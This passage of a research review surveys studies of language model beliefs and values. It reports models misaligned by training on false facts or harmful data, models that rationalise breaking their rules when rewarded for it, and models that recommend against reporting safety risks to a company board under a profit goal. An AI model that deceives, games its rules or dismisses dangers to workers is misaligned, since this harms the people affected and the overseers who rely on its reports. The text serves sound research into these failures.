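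After training, the measures of belief gave conflicting results. In open answers, the models made errors about as bad as those they had learned. On the multiple-choice test, they still favored the true answers. The more wrong the trained falsehoods were, the less well the probe separated them from the truth. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this internal inconsistency and suspect that it causes the misalignment. It resembles Elga and Rayo's access table, with one row for answering freely and another for choosing from a list.

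### Changing one fact at a time

Developers are unlikely to train a model on absurd arithmetic, but they do update models with new facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they changed one fact at a time. The 12 facts, all of which the original model clearly believed, included the result of Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership, Germany's cannabis law, and facts about Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean.

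For each fact they wrote 120 questions, some of which only touched on it, such as a Londoner's request for help planning a weekend in Paris. The model then answered them under three different prompts:

- The true version described what really happened.
- The instructed-false version told the model to answer incorrectly, on the basis of a false claim such as that Remain won the referendum, and never to admit that the claim was false.
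- The immersive-false version described a world in which Remain had won, with the consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true.

The researchers deleted these prompts before training, so the trained models saw only questions and answers. They then used a truth probe to measure how much belief in the true fact had survived:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated prompts

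A positive number means that the model still represents the truth as truer than the falsehood, and a negative number means that it now represents the falsehood as truer.

All the models trained on instructed-false answers asserted the false fact, but those that kept more of their belief in the true one were more misaligned. Across the facts, the correlation between remaining belief and misalignment was 0.96 on Betley's questions, excluding Pluto, and 0.77 on the AISI questions. The model trained on the Pluto fact was more misaligned than its remaining belief would predict.

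The immersive-false answers produced less misalignment than the instructed-false answers for all 12 facts on Betley's questions and for 11 on the AISI questions, where the two versions tied for the mitochondria fact. In most cases, the model trained on the immersive version had come to represent the false fact as true. This suggests that a model's belief about a fact can change without much damage to its values, and that the danger comes from training it to assert what it doesn't believe.

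The results of the two experiments are harder to combine because "internal inconsistency" refers to a conflict between a different pair of measures in each. In the single-fact experiment, the most misaligned models were those whose probes still favoured the truth. In the graded experiment, misalignment was greatest where the probe was worst at separating falsehood from truth, and only the multiple-choice test showed that the model still favoured the truth. A theory that the inconsistency causes the misalignment would have to specify which conflict matters.

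Surviving belief doesn't fully explain the second experiment's results either. At the same level of surviving belief, models trained on instructed-false answers were more misaligned than those trained on immersive-false ones, so something else about the answers must matter. The deleted prompt may have affected their wording. A model told to deceive may write subtly differently from one told a story, and the trained model could learn from the difference. A classifier using simple word counts could distinguish the two sets of answers 89% of the time, but only 60% of the time on a fact it had not been fitted to, where guessing would give 50%. Word counts therefore barely detect any general sign of deception the wording may carry.

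Ordinary safety checks would miss the problem. Two automated filters for harmful content flagged at most about 2% of the answers in any false-fact dataset, but at least 76% of those in datasets of dangerous medical and financial advice.

### From economics to politics

Training can also change a model's values when the answers it is trained on are defensible. For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position. The answers were in dry academic prose, named no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. Graham and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on the answers from each position.

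They measured the effect by having another model rate answers on unrelated topics from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing):

shift = average rating after training − average rating before

Averaged over ten areas outside economics, such as criminal justice and the environment, the right-leaning model shifted by −0.186 and the left-leaning one by +0.168. Even opinions on holidays and food shifted, though answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. The balanced model also shifted to the right, perhaps because GPT-4.1 started to the left of "balanced" economics.

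Some answers were extreme. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the left-leaning model argued that redistributing power usually requires violence or a credible threat of it. But the extremity did not always match the ideology. On a 0 to 1 scale, the right-leaning model's extremity rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions designed to draw out hard-right views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions designed to draw out hard-left ones. It may have learned, in part, to be more willing to say extreme things of any kind.

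Graham and colleagues compared training with prompting by showing the original GPT-4.1 five of the training examples. On economics, this moved its answers nearly as far as training did. On other topics, it usually moved them in the same direction but much less, and with the right-leaning examples it hardly moved them at all. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the trained model saw 200 examples four times each, so the wider spread of opinions after training could come from training itself or from the larger number of examples.

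Three other models gave almost the same ratings when used as judges, and a test with fixed answer options, which needed no judge, showed the same pattern. However, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data roughly halved the leftward shift and removed most of the rightward one. In a smaller model, Gemma-3 12B, the shifts were only −0.04 and +0.09.

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, January 2026) gives a reason for caution about predicting such effects. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite teams from the American South and another to name favourite teams from coastal states. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal, and he registered nine questions in advance, each answered on a scale from 0 to 9.

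Both models' political answers changed in much the same way. Both expressed more support for the right to bear arms, usually a conservative position, and for abortion, usually a liberal one. Both often rated their support for the immigration enforcement agency ICE at 0, compared with the original model's 5. When Terry asked them to explain their more radical answers, they sometimes defended those answers, but sometimes contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense. He suggests that the models may have learned to voice opinions of any kind, which the original model avoids, or may just have become less coherent.

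The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Graham and colleagues also trained models on musical taste, using answers that favoured either country music or pop and hip-hop, and found the political shifts they expected. Training on a leisure preference can therefore change a model's politics. But their training answers were conversational, and six other models classified them as sounding right-wing or left-wing. Each of Terry's answers was only a team's name, which reveals little about the fan. Together, the studies suggest that training on one topic often changes a model's opinions on others, but that experimenters can be wrong about the direction.

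### Three explanations

These results have at least three possible explanations, which make different predictions. The first is that internal inconsistency itself causes misalignment. The second is that the model infers what kind of speaker would give the answers it is trained on, and becomes more like that speaker. The third is that the model reproduces correlations in its original training text, where certain claims tend to appear alongside certain values.

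| | Inconsistency | Kind of speaker | Correlated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model comes to believe the false fact | Misalignment disappears | Misalignment shrinks, since an honest speaker would say the same | Little change |
| The training prompt openly asks for false answers | Misalignment remains | Misalignment disappears | Misalignment mostly remains |
| The answers are defensible and the model accepts them | No change in values | Values shift towards those of a typical speaker | Values shift towards whatever appears alongside such answers |

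Inconsistency explains why a coherent story did less harm than an instruction to lie. It explains the economics models less well because their training answers were defensible, although Graham and colleagues did not measure whether GPT-4.1 believed those answers. It also doesn't explain why a model that asserts something it disbelieves would develop harmful values instead of merely becoming confused.

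An essay from Anthropic, *the persona selection model*, develops the second explanation. It proposes that a language model learns in its original training to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is:

new weight of persona k ∝ old weight × P(answer | question, persona k)

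This is the update rule for a Bayesian mixture, with personas in place of world models. As in Critch's merged system, each hypothesis includes both beliefs and values, so evidence about one affects the other.

A small example shows how this could make misalignment rise with wrongness, as in the results on graded wrongness, even if inconsistency plays no part. Suppose a careless speaker and a deceiver are equally likely at first. The careless speaker makes a minor slip, such as 110 for 108, with probability 0.3, and the deceiver does so with probability 0.2. After ten such slips, the careless speaker is (0.3 / 0.2)^10, or about 58, times as likely as the deceiver. But if the careless speaker would put the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico with probability 0.001, and the deceiver with probability 0.1, two such answers make the deceiver 10,000 times as likely as the careless speaker.

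The best evidence for this explanation is that the same insecure code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned when the training prompts explicitly ask for it. On the persona account, this is because writing insecure code on request doesn't suggest malice.

Wang and colleagues broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after training on bad advice. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Personas, including a "bad boy persona", sometimes appeared in the chains of thought of models that learned to give bad answers through reinforcement learning.

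Wang and colleagues also found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, the opposite of the trend in *Knowingly Wrong*. The persona account can fit both results, since a small arithmetic error looks innocent while a small, plausible error in medical advice may look malicious. But an account that fits opposite results is harder to test. The grading could also explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues did not count absurd or satirical answers as misaligned, and the obviously wrong advice produced more of those.

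Other findings suggest that training on harmful data does not always make a model adopt a single bad character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained models on six kinds of harmful data. Some models described themselves as misaligned, but others gave harmful answers while identifying as aligned AI systems. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that such training can also damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart.

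Playing a character needn't change a model's beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures such as Darwin, and tested it on claims those figures believed but we now know are false. They also trained a copy to be misaligned and tested it on other falsehoods, including denials of historical atrocities. The table shows the shift on a scale where 0 is a typical false statement and 1 is a typical true one.

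| Training | Shift towards "true" on the probe | False claims defended when challenged | Answers that reasoned from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in a historical character's voice | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| A more thorough method of character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 (claims about historical atrocities and their perpetrators) | 56% | 82% |

The models in light role-play gave the answers Darwin would have given but mostly backed down when challenged. What the misaligned model treated as true had shifted further. Sturgeon and colleagues found the same kind of shift in another model, which they had trained only on insecure code that contains no claims about history. Here a change in conduct seems to have changed beliefs, as a change in feeling did in Rosenberg's hypnotised subjects. The probes may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds,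 but the behavioural tests support the same conclusion. The persona account could still be right if emergent misalignment changes the Assistant itself, while light role-play gives the Assistant a part to act.

The third explanation overlaps with the second, since a model can only learn from text which traits go together in a person. The two differ when a correlation makes no sense as a personality trait. Graham and colleagues asked their models 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. The original model chose options like "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" 47% of the time. The model trained on right-leaning economics chose them 54% of the time, and the one trained on left-leaning economics 42%. Conservatives presumably don't prefer clockwise more than liberals do, so a link between words explains this result better than an inferred character. The effect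 is small, however, and the models' views on criminal justice may have shifted for another reason.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) looked for the source of the correlations. They identified features that cause misalignment in four open-weight models, then searched a million web documents for text that activates them. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. But training models on these human-written documents did not reliably misalign them, so exposure to these associations is not enough. Training on question-and-answer pairs that a model had written from the same material did reliably misalign them. The persona account could explain the difference, since a story about a villain doesn't imply that the Assistant is one. But the model-written wording may also have mattered.

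### Why 12 facts don't settle it

The correlations in the single-fact experiment are unlikely to be due to chance. With 11 facts, the 95% confidence interval around 0.96 runs from about 0.85 to 0.99, though the interval for the AISI questions is much wider, from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. But the facts differ in more than how much belief survives, and those other differences might explain the correlations. The gap between the two false versions was widest for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, which are textbook knowledge, and almost vanished for some news items, such as Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize.

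A fact's familiarity could produce the correlation under any of the three explanations. A model has read the name of the largest ocean many times, so its belief should be hard to dislodge, which creates more inconsistency. Someone who gets the largest ocean wrong is probably lying or joking, which suggests a different kind of speaker from someone who gets a recent prize wrong and may just be misinformed. False versions of familiar facts may also appear in text mainly alongside jokes, lies and conspiracy theories.

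Comparing two versions of the same fact removes this problem, because the fact is equally well known in both. The versions still differ in their deleted prompts, one of which told the model to answer incorrectly. The instructed-false answers may do more harm because the model disbelieves them, or because they retain traces of deliberate deception. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues looked for such traces by measuring eight character traits in the training answers. The two versions looked similar on most traits, including evil. The instructed-false version scored higher on sycophancy, dishonesty and manipulativeness for all seven facts checked, but only the sycophancy difference was statistically clear for every fact, and it could simply reflect the instruction to go along with the claim.

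Two more experiments would help separate the explanations. In one, researchers would use synthetic documents to make a model believe the false fact, then train it on the same instructed-false answers. If misalignment disappeared, the model's beliefs would matter, and neither the wording of the answers nor their associations in text could be the whole cause. In the other, researchers would keep the model's original belief and add a training prompt that openly requests false answers. The model would still be stating what it disbelieves, but the answers would no longer suggest a dishonest speaker. This second method works for insecure code, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues have not yet tried it on false facts.

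## Goals, judgments of fact and stable values in language models

Unlike training, an instruction in a prompt doesn't change a model's weights. If a goal in the prompt still changes what the model reports as fact, the model may be reasoning towards a convenient answer, as people do, or it may just be changing its report without changing its judgment of the facts.

### A profit goal and ambiguous safety reports

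Eric So (2026), in *The Profit Alignment Problem*, had eight language models review documents for a fictional maker of household cleaning products. There were three documents, each combining a worrying sign with an expert's reassurance:

- Workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that the company tells its board only at five.
- One shift worked 20% of the hours and had 7 of the 12 near misses, which a manager put down to its good reporting habits.
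- A cleaner's average score for eye irritation was exactly on the boundary of a stricter hazard class, but its median score was below it.

One version of the prompt gave the models no overall goal. A second made profit their primary objective and warned them against both reporting routine matters and missing serious ones. A third also described the consequences of each mistake. Each model reviewed each document 50 times under each version, for a total of 3,600 trials, and a panel of three models classified the results.

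The profit goal raised the share of reviews in which the reassurance was accepted and no action was taken. The increase was 6.8 percentage points, or 5.4 points when the costs were described. The next table compares the first two prompts.

| | No goal | Profit goal |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended telling the board | 74.4% | 60.5% |
| Used financial reasons to support telling the board | 56.0% | 46.1% |
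| Used financial reasons to dismiss the risk | 24.2% | 36.1% |

Under the profit goal, the models also rated the same problems as less severe. They began to use the lowest of three severity ratings, which they had almost never chosen without a goal (0.3% of the time).

The first effect was about 21 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and over 15 for Grok 3 Mini, but close to zero for the Qwen, Gemini and Claude models. Because the eight models varied so much, the average is a poor guide to what another model would do. In a small follow-up, setting o4-mini to reason for longer cut its shift from about 20 points to 3.

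Every model raised the alarm about unambiguous dangers, such as an immediate fire hazard, regardless of its goal. This resembles the limit that Kunda found on motivated reasoning in people.

### Changed beliefs or changed reports

So argues that the goal changed how the models judged the risk, because if it had only made them less willing to act, their severity ratings would have stayed the same. But the form did not specify whether "severity" meant danger to workers or importance to the business. A model that had just learned to put profit first could use the second meaning without changing its estimate of the danger.

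Because of this ambiguity, the study relies mainly on whether models recommended telling the board. That measure is clearer, but a recommendation is a decision, and like the dam operator's orders, it should change with goals even when beliefs stay the same.

The written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. Over 99% of the chains of thought acknowledged the risk, with or without the profit goal, but the goal changed how the models used arguments about money. Without it, they more often argued that an investigation would cost less than a later liability, whereas with it they more often used money as a reason to drop the matter. That looks like the selective search for reasons in motivated reasoning. But a model's written reasoning may not show what produced its answer, and a model tailoring its answer to a profit-minded employer could write the same thing.

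Another experiment, on four of the models, removed the warnings about reporting too much or too little and varied only the goal. A profit goal raised the share of risk-dismissing reviews by 8.3 points, and growth and efficiency goals each raised it by 9.7. A safety goal changed it by 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. In So's view, the models weren't merely following instructions, because an instruction to put safety first should then have made them more cautious.

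However, motivated reasoning also predicts a shift towards caution, because a model with the goal of finding dangers should rate them as worse. A simpler explanation is that the models already had a safety goal. Every prompt in the main experiment included company policies, one of which required them to tell the board about worrying safety trends. If the follow-up kept those policies, a second instruction about safety would have added little, while a profit goal would have given the models something to weigh against safety. An agent that traded off the two goals without distorting any belief could produce the same results.

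Researchers could test this better by asking each model for the probability that a worker will be seriously hurt within a year, and asking separately what the company should do. If only the second answer changed, the goal would have affected the decision and not the belief. If the probability changed too, they could remove the goal and ask again, or use a truth probe, to check whether the model had only given the answer its employer wanted.

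The danger looks smaller to a director who reads only the report, whether the model has just adjusted the report to suit the goal or has come to believe it. But the two cases need different remedies, because asking the model directly about the danger should get an accurate answer only if the model doesn't believe its report.

### Excuses for breaking rules

A model can also distort its judgment of whether a rule applies. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught models a set of rules and then rewarded them for breaking one. In 92% of the rule-breaking answers, the models' reasoning included an argument that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for a model that received the same rewards without first learning the rules.

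Deciding whether a rule covers a case is partly classification, as in Byrnes's example of Scientology. The models that had learned the rules could, in a sense, keep them by applying them to fewer cases. But the comparison doesn't show that these models were more strongly motivated to give the forbidden answers, because a model that never learned the rules has less need to rationalize breaking them.

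### Repeating human experiments on models

Language models do not reproduce the results of human experiments on motivated reasoning very well. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political studies from 2013 to 2016 on ten models. They gave the models the original information, instructions and questions, without assigning them a personality or party.

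In one of the original studies, people gave their opinion of a 2007 energy law. Those told they would later have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position. Those told they would have to justify their opinion of the law gave much the same opinions as people given neither instruction.

The researchers compared the average human and model answers across the conditions of each study. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if two sets of numbers have the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. Tau ranged from −0.26 to 0.53, with no strong match for any model in any study. Asking some models to explain their answers, or giving them the demographic traits of the original participants, did not produce the human pattern either. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be included in all four comparisons.

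These results don't contradict So's profit experiment, because that experiment gave the models a goal. An instruction to justify one's party affiliation only makes an existing loyalty more salient, and a model without a party may have no such loyalty. Pate and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models with assigned political identities did show something like motivated reasoning, though their own test with demographic traits did not. A model that matches people poorly could still have a directional bias, but a different one from theirs.

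Two of the studies also asked how strong the arguments for and against a policy were. People's average support for a policy closely followed these ratings, with a tau of 0.79 in one study and 0.90 in the other. The models' support followed their ratings less closely, with a tau between 0.38 and 0.77 in the first study and between 0.19 and 0.66 in the second. These figures are based on group averages, so they don't show how consistent any one person was.

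### Do models have coherent preferences?

Asking whether a goal distorts a model's beliefs assumes that the model has fairly stable values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 models by asking them to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first.

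They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. Their method treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with an average μ and a variance σ², so it allows for some inconsistency. The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If x is 1 unit better on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

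Utility functions fitted the choices of larger models better. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which no utility function can represent. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of options formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose at random.

Mazeika and colleagues also found signs that models compute some values from beliefs. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of the individual candidates winning, weighted by how likely each was to win. They also wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations that could lead to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. In more capable models, the utilities of the starting situations were closer to those implied by the utilities and probabilities of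 the endings. The fit was poor when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. This suggests that the models valued the starting situations partly as means to an end and relied on what they had already learned about the world.

It is less clear that these utilities guide what models do or say elsewhere. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, but it may deny this preference when asked directly.

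### Testing preferences with ladders

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices proves little. If the values behind the choices are real, they should also predict what the model will choose when an option gets better or worse.

The researchers took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, calling each set of seven a "ladder". One ladder starts with a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes and ends with the most intense happiness of that person's life. After checking the ladders with another model, they kept 100. They had models choose between each step and 30 unrelated outcomes, with 20 trials per pair. A coherent model should choose a better step at least as often as a worse one.

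When models compared two outcomes from the same ranked series, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. But when they compared each outcome with unrelated ones, only 59.5% of the series showed no drop in preference as the outcomes improved. The project's website, also titled *Incoherent Values?*, shows GLM-4.5 Hybrid choosing between human happiness and saving one alligator from death. The model became less likely to choose happiness when it rose from mild to ordinary, and again when it rose from the person's previous peak to something even better.

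The original study linked larger models with greater coherence, but here the largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the medium-sized one. The table shows the share of series without a dip, with step-by-step reasoning off and on.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
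| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped all the GPT-5.4 models considerably, but it made GLM-4.5 Hybrid less consistent. A version of GLM-4.5 that had only its original training managed just 10.1%. This suggests that later training produces much of the coherence, perhaps by selecting one character from the many that a model can simulate. (Companies have since released stronger models than any of these, which may do better.)

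The two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures. A series has six steps that should go up, and it fails if any one of them goes down. If these failures were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about one step in twelve went down. Neighbouring steps are also deliberately similar, whereas three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 are usually far enough apart to rank easily.

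A dip isn't always a preference cycle, either. If a model chooses happiness over the alligator 90% of the time at one step and 80% at the next, it still prefers happiness both times. The test is also too lenient, because a model that always chose the alligator would pass every time, even if it ignored the happiness. Opus 4.6, which has the best score, had unusually flat results.

Ajayi and colleagues found that models respond to the ladders in broadly the right way. Knowing the step helped predict a model's choices on about 95% of the ladders. So the models seem to have real tendencies to prefer some things to others, but not a precise ranking that holds for every comparison.

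The researchers also report that models were most consistent about life and species and least consistent about religion and personal freedom. They suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text, which would fit the idea of a mind that has learned from people with incompatible outlooks. But the evidence is thin, because only one of the 100 ladders was about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

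### Arguing both sides

Researchers can test whether a model's values are stable by making small changes to an outcome or by asking about the same issue from opposite sides. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) takes the second approach, using about 115,000 pairs of prompts collected from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to explain why it believes that sweatshops are bad for workers overall, and the second asks why it believes that they are a necessary and even beneficial part of economic development.

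Another model rated the agreement between the two answers from −2 (complete disagreement) to 2 (complete agreement), and the researchers converted the average to a scale from 0 to 100. A pair counted as 50 if the tested model refused one prompt and as 100 if it refused both.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68, GPT-4o scored 25 and GPT-5 scored 26. A version of GLM-4.5 with only its original training scored 7, because it argued for whatever it was prompted to. Reasoning again had mixed effects, raising the score of one Qwen3 model from 43 to 57 but making no difference to Claude Sonnet 4's. The rating model's scores were also somewhat low. It gave an average of 82 to pairs that the researchers had written to agree completely, while people gave a sample of them 99.

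Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation between models to refusals, but their figures suggest that refusals matter less, at least for the Claude models. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused both prompts in 15% of pairs and one prompt in 30%. Pairs with a refusal account for about 30 of its 69 points, and the remaining pairs average about 71. The same calculation gives about 69 for Claude Sonnet 4, which refused much less often. However, Sonnet 4 said in nearly a quarter of its answers that it lacked enough information, which makes it easier to avoid contradicting itself.

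A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has unstable values. The prompts ask the model to defend a position, and it may do so as a debater would, even though the phrase "you believe" makes its answer look like a report of its own views.

The contradictory answers often differ about facts as well as values. In the sweatshop example, one answer describes the factories as trapping workers in exploitation, and the other describes them as a stepping stone out of extreme poverty. Each description supports the answer's verdict, much like the beliefs in the two settled states of the network about the student accused of cheating. Unlike the participants in those experiments, a single model can produce both answers.

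Gupta and colleagues suggest that training a model to have consistent beliefs would also make its values more consistent, because people's values often rest on beliefs. This should reconcile the sweatshop answers if they differ only about what the factories do to workers' lives, but it wouldn't settle how to weigh higher wages against unsafe buildings. Gupta and colleagues also point out that such training would require detecting logical contradictions inside a neural network, which nobody yet knows how to do.

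### A stable average

A model's answers can vary from one question to the next and still have a stable average. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked each of 106 models 150,000 questions and compared the answers with survey responses from about 95,000 people around the world. They placed both on the same ten scales, which measure values such as security, tradition and achievement.

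The models' average values were much more tightly clustered than people's. Most models were further from the closest national group than any two national groups were from each other. About 92% of this distance came from differences in average values, and the rest from differences in how much the answers varied. Mazeika and colleagues had likewise found that more capable models have more similar utilities.

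Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have a stable core of values and that their answers vary around it. Their averages support this, but part of their evidence for the variation comes from a task that has little to do with values. They asked two models to predict which emoji went with a short message, and over half of the questions got different answers across five attempts. A stable average is also of limited use for predicting a single decision, since a model could value security highly overall and still ignore it in a particular case.

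### Stated values and advice

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, compared the values that models endorse with the advice they give. They collected 4,941 personal dilemmas and asked each model whether its advice would encourage, discourage or be neutral toward each of ten values. The model then wrote the advice, either immediately or after four steps of reasoning. Two other models identified the values in the advice.

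The next table shows how well the advice matched the stated values in a sample of 500 dilemmas. A perfect match scores 1, and random labels would score about 0.3.

| | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Reasoning made the match slightly worse for three of the four models. Values such as power, achievement and stimulation often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice, while security and concern for others were more likely to carry over. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that later training teaches models to express socially acceptable values, even when their reasoning includes others. They also report that correcting the finished advice improved the match more than correcting the reasoning did.

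The gap may partly reflect the scoring method, which counted a value as neutral if the advice didn't mention it. If a model says it would encourage both security and tradition, but its advice mentions only security, it loses credit for tradition. Good advice is usually about one or two things, so even an adviser with perfectly steady values would score below 1. This doesn't explain why reasoning lowered the score, unless reasoning made the advice more focused.

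### When inconsistency is justified

Some changes in a model's moral answers are reasonable responses to changed facts. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) describes a test that translates answers into formal logic and looks for contradictions. In one example, a model's first utilitarian answer requires it to distribute resources equally, but a later one allows it to favour the busiest branches because this does more good. These answers contradict each other, but a utilitarian should change the recommended distribution when the expected benefits change. The mistake was to call equal shares obligatory without adding "as long as they do the most good".

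In *Position* (2026), Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues argue that models should be "reasonably morally inconsistent". They distinguish six meanings of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency in each sense is sometimes justified and even desirable. In their view, tests that treat consistency as always good are misguided and may do harm. Training a model to score well on such a test might teach it to ignore morally relevant differences between cases.

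They concede that consistency remains desirable, and that a model should depart from it only for recognisable moral or contextual reasons, which it should make clear. This is compatible with Ajayi and colleagues' main argument, that people can't trust an agent if its choices in one situation give them no basis for predicting its choices in another. If a model explains why two cases differ, people can use that explanation to predict its choices.

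GLM-4.5 Hybrid's choices about the alligator still fail by this standard, because a person's greater happiness is no reason to care less about it. An adviser does nothing wrong by leaving out tradition when the dilemma doesn't involve it. The opposite answers about sweatshops would be acceptable if the model labeled each as the best case for one side, made on request, but not if it presented both as its own opinion.
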